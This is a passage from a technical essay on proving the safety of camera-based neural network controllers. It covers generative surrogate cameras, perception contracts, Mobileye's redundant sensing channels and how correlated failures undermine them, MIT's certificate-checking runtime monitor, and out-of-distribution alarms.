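A white centre line might have brightness 0.8 on asphalt with brightness 0.4. If dusk halves both values, the line's pixels change by 0.4, so a proof that covers dusk must allow each pixel to change by at least that much. But an allowance of only 0.2 already includes an image in which line and asphalt both have brightness 0.6 and the line has disappeared. No network could steer by that image, so the proof would fail however good the network was. An allowance of 0.02 keeps the line visible but excludes dusk. It also excludes a slightly different viewpoint, because moving the line sideways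 by one pixel changes the pixels along its edges by 0.4.

Fog and dusk change all the pixels together. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel with grey:

t × clear brightness + (1 − t) × grey.

Varying a single number, t, from 1 down to 0.5 produces a range of foggy images in which the line is always visible. Real scenes are harder to reduce to a few numbers, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there was no established method for modelling the range of images a system might encounter.

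### A generative model in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by learning the range of images from examples. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) as a surrogate camera, which produces the images a camera would see in a given state. In a GAN, one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other.

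The task was a small version of TaxiNet with images of 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Connecting its output to the steering network makes one larger network, which existing verifiers can handle because it has four inputs instead of 128.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering that any generated image could cause, and the team used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could enter next. They marked every cell off the runway as unsafe, then repeatedly marked any cell from which the aircraft might enter a marked one. This way of calculating where a system can go is called reachability analysis. Unmarked cells are certainly safe, but marked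 cells may be safe too, because the bounds are wider than necessary.

The proof shows that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move close to its centre within a few seconds, for every image the generator could produce. The 10,000 training images came from a 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. The proof would therefore not cover an intersection like the one that confused the earlier version of TaxiNet, unless that stretch contained one.

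The first generator was also too complex for most verifiers, so the team trained a simpler network to imitate it. Another simplified version, trained as a GAN, showed signs of producing too little variety. This is dangerous in a surrogate because it makes the proof easier. If the generator never produces a worn centre line, the proof can succeed even if the steering network fails on one.

### Ten thousand braking situations

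*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) improved the verification and introduced a harder benchmark. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres a second. Twenty times a second, one network uses a 32-by-32-pixel image to estimate the car's distance from the obstacle, and another uses that estimate and the car's true speed to control the brakes. The verifier must determine whether the car always stops in time. The benchmark divides the starting distances and speeds into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each spanning 0.6 metres in distance and 0.3 metres a second in speed.

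Their method left 38 per cent of the cells undecided in the grayscale version. In September 2026, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, decided all of them. It also tackled the colour version, for which nobody had published results at this frame rate.

| Version and method | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
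| Grayscale, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale, new procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

All but one of the 3,868 undecided grayscale cells turned out to be safe, so the earlier method had been too cautious. Settling them took about 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours. On the colour version, the procedure had not yet reached 1,822 of the undecided cells, and the team estimates that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

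The procedure first simulates 5,000 runs per cell and marks a cell as unsafe if it finds a single confirmed crash. For each remaining cell, it calculates an enclosure around every distance and speed the car could reach at each step. The enclosures are slightly too large, and each is calculated from the one before, so the excess grows over as many as 238 steps. Cai and colleagues reduced this excess by "unrolling" several steps into one large network, which lets the verifier track how distance and speed depend on each other. In the new procedure, unrolling decided only three cells, and the team doesn't yet know why it helped so little.

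Backward analysis, which finds the states from which a crash is still possible, helped far more. The procedure first works forwards to find the states the car could be in partway through the journey, then shows that none of them can lead to a crash in the time remaining. This proved safety for 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells.

The unsafe third of the grid says little about the camera. Full braking slows this car by 7.93 m/s², so from speed v it needs

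v² / (2 × 7.93)

metres to stop. In about 32 per cent of the grid, the car starts closer to the obstacle than that and would crash even with perfect perception. That accounts for about nine-tenths of the unsafe cells. With the images the surrogate produces, the networks therefore brake almost as well as physics allows.

The benchmark is simpler than a road because the obstacle never moves and the brakes respond to each image with no delay. At top speed, a car would travel almost 16 of the 60 metres during the average delay measured in Autoware, 522 ms. The team also replaced the colour benchmark's original perception network, which uses attention, a design for which verifiers compute poor bounds. In ten GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the replacement and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the replacement's average distance error was 0.38 metres, more than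 twice the larger attention network's 0.17, so a developer may have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

The proofs also depend on the verifier's arithmetic. The team calculated the bounds in 32-bit numbers and does not claim that the bounds account for every rounding error.

### The camera becomes a premise

These calculations prove that the car is safe if the real camera produces only images that the surrogate can also produce. Taken literally, this condition is false, because a generated image almost never matches a real one pixel for pixel. Katz and colleagues recognised this and used a verifier to measure the distance from each training image to the nearest image their generator could produce. They used these distances to compare generators, but the distances don't show what the steering network would do with the real image.

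Of the two braking surrogates, the new colour one reproduces camera images more faithfully than the grayscale GAN. On 2,487 simulated camera frames, it scored 0.823 for structural similarity, and the GAN scored 0.449. Structural similarity measures how well a generated image preserves the structure of the real one, with 1 for a perfect match. The completely decided benchmark therefore uses the less faithful surrogate, the GAN. The comparison may understate the GAN's quality, because its training images are unpublished and may have shown different conditions.

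One possible repair is to add a margin around every generated image, wide enough to include the real one. The colour surrogate's typical error is 0.118 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that is a distance of

√3,072 × 0.118 ≈ 6.5.

Suppose a distant obstacle fills four pixels and differs from the road by 0.5 in all three colours. Painting over it changes the image by only √12 × 0.5, or about 1.7. A margin of 6.5 would therefore include images with no obstacle, and the proof would fail for the same reason as the one that allowed for dusk.

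Akinwande and colleagues instead try to make the premise easier to examine. The grayscale surrogate is a GAN whose images vary with four numbers, each between −0.01 and 0.01. These numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what weather or lighting that range represents. The colour surrogate, which they call a stochastic world model, takes the height of the sun as its input, from 0 to 90 degrees. The proof allows the height to change at every step, so it covers every sequence of heights, including a sun that stays low.

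An assessor can see from that range that fog, rain and a dirty lens are not among the inputs. All the training images show one simulated town. Listing the conditions also doesn't prove that the surrogate reproduces them correctly. The team measured its accuracy only by experiment, and says that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera.

The premise matters less when the verifier finds a crash, because engineers can recreate the situation in front of a real camera and see whether the car fails there too. When the verifier finds that a cell is safe, they have no single case to check. The team cites work by Ward and colleagues in which failures found in world models carried over to real robots. This supports using surrogates to find faults, but it doesn't show that a car is safe if it never fails in the surrogate.

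### Perception contracts

Another approach avoids modeling images by basing the proof on an assumption about the network's estimates. This assumption, called a perception contract, limits the perception error as a function of state and environment, and the controller's safety proof relies on that limit. The estimate that reaches the controller may have only one or two values, while an image may have thousands.

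Lane keeping shows how engineers can derive such a limit. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane of 3.5 metres can move 0.85 metres either way from the centre. Suppose that at every step the controller moves the car back by half its estimated offset. If the true offset is d and the estimate is wrong by e, the new offset is

d − ½(d + e) = ½(d − e).

This stays within 0.85 metres whenever

|e| ≤ 1.7 − |d|.

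In the middle of the lane, the network's estimate of the car's position can be wrong by up to 1.7 metres without the car leaving the lane. At the edge, the limit falls to 0.85 metres. Engineers can calculate these limits without looking at an image. They then compare the network's estimates with measured positions to check that the errors stay within the limits. If they always do, the car stays in its lane, even if every error is in the same direction.

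Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied the idea to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2,300 metres from the touchdown area on a 3-degree slope. The aircraft's state has too many dimensions for a one-line derivation, so they fitted a contract to estimates collected at many positions under many lighting conditions. The contract gives an average estimate for each state and a radius around it that contains most of the observed estimates. They then used reachability analysis to check whether an aircraft whose errors stayed within the contract would land safely. If not, an algorithm narrowed the range of conditions and repeated the process until it found a proof or a counterexample. It identified lighting conditions in which the landing was safe and others, such as a sun low on the horizon, that could make it unsafe.

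This gives an operational design domain based on what the controller can tolerate, which is more useful to a certifier than a developer's guess at acceptable weather. The evidence that the network keeps to the contract is weaker. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed. For 99.9 per cent confidence that the true share within the contract is no more than one percentage point below the measured share, it is

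ln(1,000) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500.

But the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it counts, so a separate test set would be safer.

The share also describes individual estimates, whereas the safety proof requires every estimate in a landing to conform. If a landing uses 500 estimates and 95 per cent conform, an average of 25 will break the contract. Reducing the average to one violation in 20 landings would require 99.99 per cent of estimates to conform.

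### A separate error bound for each region

In work from December 2025, Geng and colleagues treat a whole run as one example. They divide the state space into regions and use conformal prediction to bound the error in each. A run's score for a region is its largest error there, so the bounds hold however the errors within a run are correlated. For 95 per cent confidence overall, the regions share a 5 per cent chance of failure. With seven regions and equal shares, each bound may fail in 0.71 per cent of runs. Reachability analysis then uses the bounds as worst-case errors to calculate everywhere the vehicle could go.

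Using a separate error bound for each region helps when accuracy depends on where the vehicle is. With a single bound, the analysis has to assume the largest error everywhere, and the enclosures grow at every step. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions so far, chose the boundaries between regions. It gave priority to regions the vehicle visits often and to errors early in a run, which have longer to spread.

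The team tested the method on Mountain Car, a valley-climbing task like the one Peper and colleagues used. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. The table compares the method's regions with those from an earlier method that sets a separate bound for each time step. A smaller total width means a more precise prediction of where the car can be.

| Error bounds | Total width of enclosures | Computing hours |
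|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.5–9.8 | 96–116 |
| 4 regions | 5.3 | 107–111 |
| 7 regions | 4.4 | 256–283 |
| One per time step | 5.5–6.6 | 48–49 |

Using seven regions gave enclosures about a fifth narrower than the earlier method's best result, but took more than five times as long. Using two regions gave worse results than using none. The time increases because the verifier has to follow each side separately when an enclosure crosses a boundary.

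For a simulated model racing car with lidar, the method guaranteed a distance of about 21 centimetres from the walls in a bend, a small gain over the earlier method's 20. The proof took over 200 hours for five seconds of driving. Merging similar branches of the calculation saved time but made the result less precise. With at most 50 branches, the proof took 74 hours and the guaranteed distance was still 19.9 centimetres. With at most 25, the distance fell to 9 centimetres.

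These guarantees need no surrogate camera, but they are statistical. They apply to random starting points and to images like those in the calibration runs. The blur in the Mountain Car test was new to the network but was in the calibration data, so the test doesn't show what would happen if blur appeared only after calibration. The number of runs also limits the confidence. Covering seven regions at 95 per cent confidence takes at least 139 runs, and at 99.9999 per cent it would take about seven million.

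### Correcting an estimate while driving

A contract specifies which estimates are acceptable in a given true state, but a moving vehicle has only the estimate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) invert the contract in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. For each estimate, their software infers the set of true states that could have produced it, then controls the car as if the riskiest of them were the true one. If the detector puts the car ahead at 30 metres, but such readings in fog have come from distances as short as 22 metres, the software brakes as if the car were 22 metres away.

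They tested this in a driving simulator on a car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle in front. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. Every run was safe with perfect perception. With two standard networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes, the car was safe in clear weather but crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and increased the average journey time by only 2.8 per cent.

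In the other 12, the true state was at some point outside the inferred set, so the condition for the safety proof did not hold. The sets came from a network trained on 5,000 examples, and on test data they contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. One of the three controllers was safe in every scenario after correction, while another accounted for nine of the 12 failures. The controller affects which states the car gets into, so a test of the inferred sets with one controller may not be valid for another.

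Acting on the riskiest state also assumes that any action safe in that state is safe in the less risky ones. This is reasonable when the uncertain state is the distance to the car ahead and nothing is close behind. The assumption is harder to meet for steering. If the car could be near either edge of the lane, steering away from one edge moves it towards the other, so no single state is the cautious one to assume.

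### Images calculated from geometry

For some objects, engineers can calculate the camera image instead of training a model to generate it. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) do this for flat objects of known shape, such as road signs and runway markings. From the object's dimensions and the camera's focal length, they derive a model that draws the object in black and white as seen from any position. They then use the model to train and test a network that estimates the camera's position from the image.

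They test the network on a grid of positions and extend the result to the positions in between. The largest possible error is

(δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L₁ limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. δ is the greatest distance between two positions that produce identical images, which no network could tell apart. For a slow-vehicle sign, with a spacing of 50 mm, the bound was

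50 × (1 × 0.1651 + 1) + 375.4 ≈ 434 mm.

Most of that is the network's worst error on the grid. With runway markings scaled to 30 centimetres long and the camera only 1.2 to 4 metres away, the bound was 2.03 metres, which is far too wide for landing.

The typical error was much smaller, 57 mm for the sign. A conventional geometric method had a typical error of 3.7 mm, but it produced no usable estimate for 16 per cent of the images, and its rotation error reached 66 degrees. The network produced an estimate for every image, and its rotation error never exceeded 11.5 degrees. A certifier may well prefer the network, since a rare large error can do more harm than a small constant one.

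The formula's values for δ and L₁ need more support. The team set δ to zero because no two positions on the grid gave identical images, but it acknowledges that positions much closer together than 50 mm can. The formula also uses L₁ = 1. In a black-and-white image, each pixel switches at some exact camera position, so an arbitrarily small movement can change the image by a whole pixel, and strictly no finite L₁ is large enough. The error the formula omits may be small, since with this value of L₂, even 100 wrong pixels would move the estimate by only 1.7 mm.

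The geometric model removes much of the doubt about whether a generated image is realistic, but only for a known flat object that is fully in view, and no similar formula exists for a pedestrian. The bound permits a limited number of wrong pixels, which a large obstruction or a general change in lighting can exceed. Other software must convert the camera's output to black and white and remove the background before the network processes it.

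### Checking the premise

All these methods depend on something that must be measured, whether the surrogate's accuracy, the share of estimates within a contract or the number of wrong pixels. This is normal in engineering. For example, a proof that a bridge will stand assumes a strength for its steel, which a laboratory can test.

Perception researchers often don't say precisely what the laboratory should test. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems. It found that assumptions about sensing and perception were often too vague, and that papers rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks at all. Li and colleagues argue that a guarantee about a model applies to the real system only when its assumptions hold there, and they want researchers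 to describe and test those assumptions.

Testing how well the surrogate matches the camera brings back the statistical limits that the proofs were meant to avoid. Suppose engineers defined an acceptable match, and all 2,487 frames in the braking study met it. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.12 per cent of images could fail to match, which at 20 images a second is one every 41 seconds. The frames come from only 50 simulated runs, and a mismatch might tend to last for a whole run, for example under an unusual sky. In that case, up to 6 per cent of runs could contain images that the proof does not cover.

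## Mobileye's separate sensing channels and MIT's independent checker

Engineers often make a system reliable by duplicating parts that are not very reliable. If a pump and its backup each fail in 1 of every 1,000 uses, both should fail together in about 1 in a million, provided that their failures are independent. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, applies this reasoning to perception. Around 2020, researchers at MIT instead left the perception system unproven and had a small program check its evidence before the vehicle acted.

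### Mobileye's argument

In a 2020 post, *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Mobileye chief executive Amnon Shashua estimates that American drivers crash about once every 50,000 hours. He calls these crashes with injuries, though the six million a year he counts is closer to the total for all reported crashes. If 100,000 robotaxis each drove five hours a day and crashed a tenth as often as people, the fleet would have a crash every day. At a thousandth of the human rate, or one crash in 50 million hours, it would have one about every 100 days. Shashua regards that as the minimum standard an operator could accept.

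Mobileye builds two complete perception channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each channel must detect everything by itself, whereas many developers fuse the data from all their sensors into one picture of the road. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company has built one development vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone.

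The next premise is that developers can test each channel separately against a modest failure rate. If the channels fail independently, their rates multiply, so each may fail once in

√50,000,000 ≈ 7,071 hours.

By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 21,000 failure-free hours for each channel, compared with 150 million for a single fused system. These numbers agree with Mobileye's own figures of tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of hours. Mobileye adds that a fused system would need the larger amount again after every software update.

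Squaring an hourly failure rate gives the chance that both channels fail at some point in the same hour. Failures that last a second would overlap far less often, so if the channels were independent, the design would comfortably beat its target.

Shashua compares the channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are very unlikely to crash at the same moment. The comparison works for software faults, but a single physical event, such as getting soaked, could disable both phones.

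Mobileye gave more detailed reasons in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which aimed for aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera is less likely to react to those objects but works less well in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in it and lidar tends to report false ones. The 2017 version used a majority vote among three subsystems. With two, a car that brakes when either reports an obstacle gets the false alarms of both, and a car that waits for both to agree gets the misses of both. With three, a dangerous error of either kind requires two subsystems to be wrong.

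Errors in the channels are hard to count because Mobileye defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash, but tests perception offline on recorded data. Recordings can show that a detector missed a car, but not whether the miss would have caused a crash.

### The design in 2026

Mobileye's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed with US regulators in early 2026, still describes separate vision and radar–lidar subsystems. Mobileye now combines their outputs with a scheme called Primary/Guardian/Fallback. The guardian checks whether the primary output is acceptable, and the vehicle uses the fallback if it is not. If only the primary is wrong, or if the guardian wrongly rejects a good primary output, the vehicle still has a good fallback. The scheme therefore fails only when two of the three are wrong at once, which Mobileye says gives a "quadratic improvement" in precision.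 Mobileye also describes its new imaging radar as having "almost fully independent failure modes" from the cameras.

The two products built on this design, Chauffeur for private cars and Drive for robotaxis, were not yet in commercial use when Mobileye filed the report. More than 230 million vehicles contain its chips, mostly in driver-assistance systems that leave a person in charge. The company plans to run its own robotaxi service in an American city (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). Until that service starts, there is no record of driverless commercial use to compare with Waymo's.

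Mobileye has also changed its safety target. Shashua had earlier called a thousandfold improvement over human drivers a must. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask only for a time between failures at least as good as the human figure. They add a duty to eliminate unreasonable risk, because people also expect drivers not to be reckless, however good their average record. The lower target is much easier to demonstrate statistically, but the new duty requires a judgement about which risks are reasonable, which more test hours cannot provide.

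### What a small correlation does

Statisticians measure how far two kinds of failure occur together by their correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the channels always fail together. If each channel fails with probability p, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.0001 and no correlation, that is 1 in 100 million. With ρ = 0.01 it is

0.00000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.00000101,

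or about one in a million, roughly 100 times as often.

A correlation of 0.01, which would be negligible in most research, means here that when one channel fails, the other also fails about 1 per cent of the time, instead of 0.01 per cent. When p is very small, ρ is roughly the share of one channel's failures that the other also has. A second channel, however good, can therefore reduce failures by a factor of at most about 1/ρ.

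In Mobileye's example, two channels that each fail once in 7,071 hours would fail together about once in 700,000 hours if their hourly failures had a correlation of 0.01. That is 14 times better than Shashua's figure for human drivers, rather than 1,000 times, and his fleet would have a crash every day or two. Halving each channel's failure rate would cut joint failures by three-quarters if the channels were independent, but only by about half if the correlation were well above each channel's hourly failure probability.

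The 2017 paper allows for some dependence by assuming that the probability of a joint failure is at most c times what it would be if failures were independent. It treats c as a modest constant, but with p = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.01, c is 101.

Channels don't need to share any hardware or software to reach that level. Suppose heavy spray affects one image in a hundred, and both channels work perfectly the rest of the time. In spray, each fails on 1 per cent of images, independently of the other. Each then has an overall failure rate of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the probability that both fail is

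0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

This is the same one in a million, and the correlation is 0.0099. That correlation can arise just from both channels performing worse in the same conditions. Some conditions can prevent every sensor on the car from detecting a hazard. For example, a child behind a parked van is hidden from cameras, lidar and usually radar. Mobileye's channels also feed a system with one set of maps and one set of driving rules, so a mistake in the maps or rules could undo the benefit of having two channels.

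### Programs and networks that fail together

Researchers had already found this problem in ordinary software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each program on the same million test cases.

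The programs were good, and six never failed. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 130. Students who had never worked together made mistakes on the same difficult inputs, sometimes for different reasons. Separate development still helped, since most failures affected only one program. The experiment undermined the practice of multiplying individual failure rates to estimate how often programs would fail together. Butler and Finelli of NASA also rejected that practice a few years later.

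Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...*, measured the same effect in pairs of small neural networks trained to recognise handwritten letters. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Giving one network a different design made almost no difference. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation to 0.58. For networks trained on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, using separate images lowered it from about 0.74 to 0.65.

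They also tried training networks to make different mistakes, by penalising each one for repeating the other's errors. A mild penalty improved the pair's joint accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5 per cent. A very strong one reduced the correlation to below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from 91 to 72 per cent.

Showing five networks a three-dimensional digit, each from a different angle, helped more, with an average correlation of about 0.25. This is the closest the study comes to using separate sensors, but a rotated digit is a poor stand-in for radar, which sends out its own radio waves and measures something a camera can't, so cameras and radar may well share fewer errors. The networks were also wrong on a large share of the images, and such frequent errors could be correlated differently from the very rare ones that matter for certification. The results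 are a reason to measure independence rather than assume it, but they don't provide a value of ρ for a car.

### Proving that failures are rarely shared

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how correlation affects the cost of testing. Their most favourable case requires a vehicle to be ten times safer than a human driver, measured by deaths, and allows perception to cause half of the remaining risk. The labelling costs below use their lowest estimate, about €0.78 a frame.

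| Design | Frames to label | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two channels, independent | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two channels, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |
| Three channels, independent | 1.5 million | €1.2 million |
| Three channels, correlation 0.01 | 5 billion | €3.9 billion |

The rows for independent channels look affordable, but they leave out the cost of showing that the channels are independent. For two channels to give nearly the full benefit, ρ must be no larger than about p. Gottschalk and colleagues show that ruling out a larger correlation takes about

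z² / p²

pairs of results, where z² depends on the confidence required and is about 2.7 at 95 per cent. With p = 0.0001, that is 270 million pairs, even if the true correlation is zero. Testing the whole system directly for a joint failure rate of 1 in 100 million would take 300 million. The saving has disappeared, because limiting how often two channels fail together means watching for joint failures, and those are exactly as rare as the system failures that developers hoped not to have to wait for.

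It is feasible to support the looser claim that ρ is no more than about 0.01, which takes about 3 million independent pairs without a joint failure. The camera channel can be expected to fail in about 300 of those pairs, and the radar–lidar channel must be right in all of them. Engineers can collect 300 camera failures sooner by seeking out glare, spray and darkness, but the result then applies to that mixture of conditions, not to ordinary driving.

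Comparing the two channels can also help find mistakes in either one. If the cameras detect a car and the radar and lidar don't, at least one channel is wrong, and software can record the disagreement without anyone labelling the scene. A fleet could count single failures this way. Joint failures are harder to count, because when both channels miss a pedestrian there is no disagreement to record. A labelled test can overcount joint failures, because a wrong label makes two correct channels appear to fail together.

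Mobileye has recordings from billions of miles of driving with its assistance systems. These provide a lot of evidence about cameras, but they can show the camera and radar–lidar channels failing together only where the car carried both.

### A monitor that checks evidence

A second component can also act as a runtime monitor, which checks the main system and blocks anything unsafe. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue that a monitor for a self-driving car should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when there is real danger, and prevent accidents across a wide range of normal conditions.

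They argue that a conventional monitor can't have all three. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple and rarely intervenes without cause, but it may brake too late to avoid a crash. To do better, a monitor needs a perception system about as complicated as the one it is checking.

Snow shows the difficulty. Lidar pulses bounce off snowflakes, so some points in the scan appear to be obstacles just ahead of the car. A simple monitor could count the nearby points and stop the car above a threshold. A threshold of 10 per cent of all points stops the car in heavy snow on an empty road, while a threshold of 90 per cent lets it hit a motorcycle. Filtering out the snow properly takes complicated software, which is hard to verify.

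Chow and colleagues leave the filtering to the main system. Before the car drives on, the main system must give the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and a selection of lidar points that support it. Each point is evidence that a laser pulse travelled unobstructed to the place where it was reflected. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the car's stopping distance, that they span the lane, and that the gaps between them are too small to hide an obstacle of a given size.

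Checking is easier than perceiving because the monitor never has to identify snow. If the main system discards snowflakes, enough points from beyond them remain to fill the lane. If it mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards that, no points from beyond the branch can fill the hole, and the monitor rejects the certificate. The main system can't invent points to fill it, because the lidar unit signs its data cryptographically. The main system can choose the points with any method, including a neural network that nobody understands.

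Chow's team built this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped paper confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. They then made the main system wrongly filter out thin plastic cables, which represented branches, and the monitor prevented the car from proceeding. The monitor had 82 lines of code, few enough to verify formally, and the software that prepared the certificates had 2,231. The experiment tested the monitor but did not prove it correct.

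A version for lane markings was less convincing. The main system sends the monitor a camera image and the lane lines it has found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, are the right distance apart, and match bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several errors, but it also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or other cars covered it. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 70 mph travels almost 6 metres.

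Sunlight on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line. The team therefore added lidar points to show that the lines lay on the ground. The monitor then rejected a strip of tape that the team had raised on a platform to imitate a barrier. But the monitor had to accept the main system's estimate of where the ground was, so that part of the perception software remained unchecked.

### What the monitor takes on trust

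A signature shows that a reading came from the lidar unit, but not that the reading is right. The safety argument still depends on the lidar measuring distances correctly, being mounted where the software expects, and supplying recent points. A pulse that reflects off a wet or mirrored surface may return a distance that is too long, and a monitor would use that point as evidence of clear road.

The sensor's resolution sets another limit. With the team's settings, the permitted gap between points is 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres but 90 centimetres at 96 metres, which is the stopping distance at 70 mph. A certificate for that speed rules out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. The lidar also scans in only 16 rows, so a horizontal barrier arm at a car-park exit can fall between two of them. And the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

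The lidar certificate also describes only the lane's current state. In Tempe, Uber's software placed the woman partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 28 metres away. The permitted gap at that distance is about 26 centimetres, so the monitor would probably have rejected the certificate, however the software had classified her. With full braking at 9 m/s², the car needed about 21 metres to stop, which left roughly 0.4 seconds to run the check and engage the brakes. But the monitor would have accepted certificates while she was crossing the neighbouring lane, when a driver who saw her would already have slowed down.

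### Alarms for unfamiliar images

Many monitors check for inputs unlike the network's training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts such inputs by what has changed. The object may belong to a class missing from the training data, such as a dog if the data included no dogs. The class may be familiar but look different, as when people put on winter coats or a truck lies on its side. Fog or a faulty sensor may have degraded the whole image, or someone may have altered the scene to deceive the network. A backup sensor can help when a camera is faulty, but not when winter coats change how people look.

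Ferreira and colleagues warn against equating unfamiliar inputs with unsafe ones. A network may recognise a pedestrian in weather it has never seen, and it may miss one on a clear day much like its training data. They recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches, because a monitor that is excellent at spotting unfamiliar images may still miss most of the errors.

Even unfamiliar images are hard to detect reliably. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested two common scores for doing so, using a classifier for small photographs. They set each score's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of familiar images. A score based on the network's confidence missed 51 per cent of the unfamiliar images on average, and their own score missed 33 per cent. Later methods have done better on some collections of images, but the rates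 vary widely with the kind of unfamiliar image, and a vehicle's developers can't collect every kind in advance.

At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means 1,800 false alarms an hour. If 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a million images include 1,000 unfamiliar ones. The better monitor catches 670 of these but also raises 49,950 false alarms, so only 1.3 per cent of its alarms are real. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms and increases the misses.

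Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove most false alarms if these were independent, but the cause of one is often still there in the next image, as with the shadow that confused TaxiNet. A monitor also behaves like a second channel. If it misses a third of the network's errors, it cuts undetected errors to a third. Cutting them by several orders of magnitude would require its misses to be rare and almost uncorrelated with the network's errors.

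### When stopping is dangerous

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle has something safer to do. Steiner says in *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars* that such cars must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault. Many machines can switch off, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway, on a level crossing or in a tunnel may create a worse danger than the one it detected. An aircraft on its final approach can't stop at all, so it usually climbs away and tries again, guided by other instruments.

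Whether to stop depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. If stopping causes harm S on average and driving on through a real danger causes harm H, stopping is better when

q × H > S,

where q is the share of alarms that are real. With q at 1.3 per cent, the car should stop only if driving on through a real danger is at least 76 times as harmful as stopping. That may well be true on a quiet street at 20 mph, and it is much less likely on a busy motorway.

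Slowing down is often a better first response. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 96 metres at 70 mph needs about 24 at 35 mph. MIT's monitor could then accept a certificate covering a quarter of the distance. The permitted gap between points at that range is only about 23 centimetres, small enough to reveal the motorcycle that the certificate for 70 mph could miss. Hard braking is also risky if another car is close behind. Mobileye said in 2017 that a car should already be driving slowly in fog, so that a sudden stop for a false obstacle would do little harm.

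Shashua argues that a car with separate channels can lose one and keep driving on the other, whereas a car with a single fused system has to stop at once if that system fails. If the remaining channel fails once in 7,071 hours, driving for five minutes to the next exit carries a risk of about 1 in 85,000. That is probably safer than stopping in a live lane, but only if the fault was confined to the lost channel. If heavy spray disabled the cameras, for example, the radar and lidar are also likely to be working less well than their average failure rate suggests.

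For cars with someone in the driver's seat, Mobileye plans a "minimum risk maneuver" that stops the car at the roadside if the person doesn't take over. A robotaxi can also ask a remote operator for advice, for example on choosing another route. Pulling over still requires perception, because the car has to find the hard shoulder and check that nobody is standing on it. As a precaution similar to Autoware's emergency stop, the car can always keep a stopping path ready, based on the last images that passed every check. But the longer the car takes to stop, the more likely someone is to have moved into that path.

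## A pedestrian-braking safety case and the rules regulators are writing

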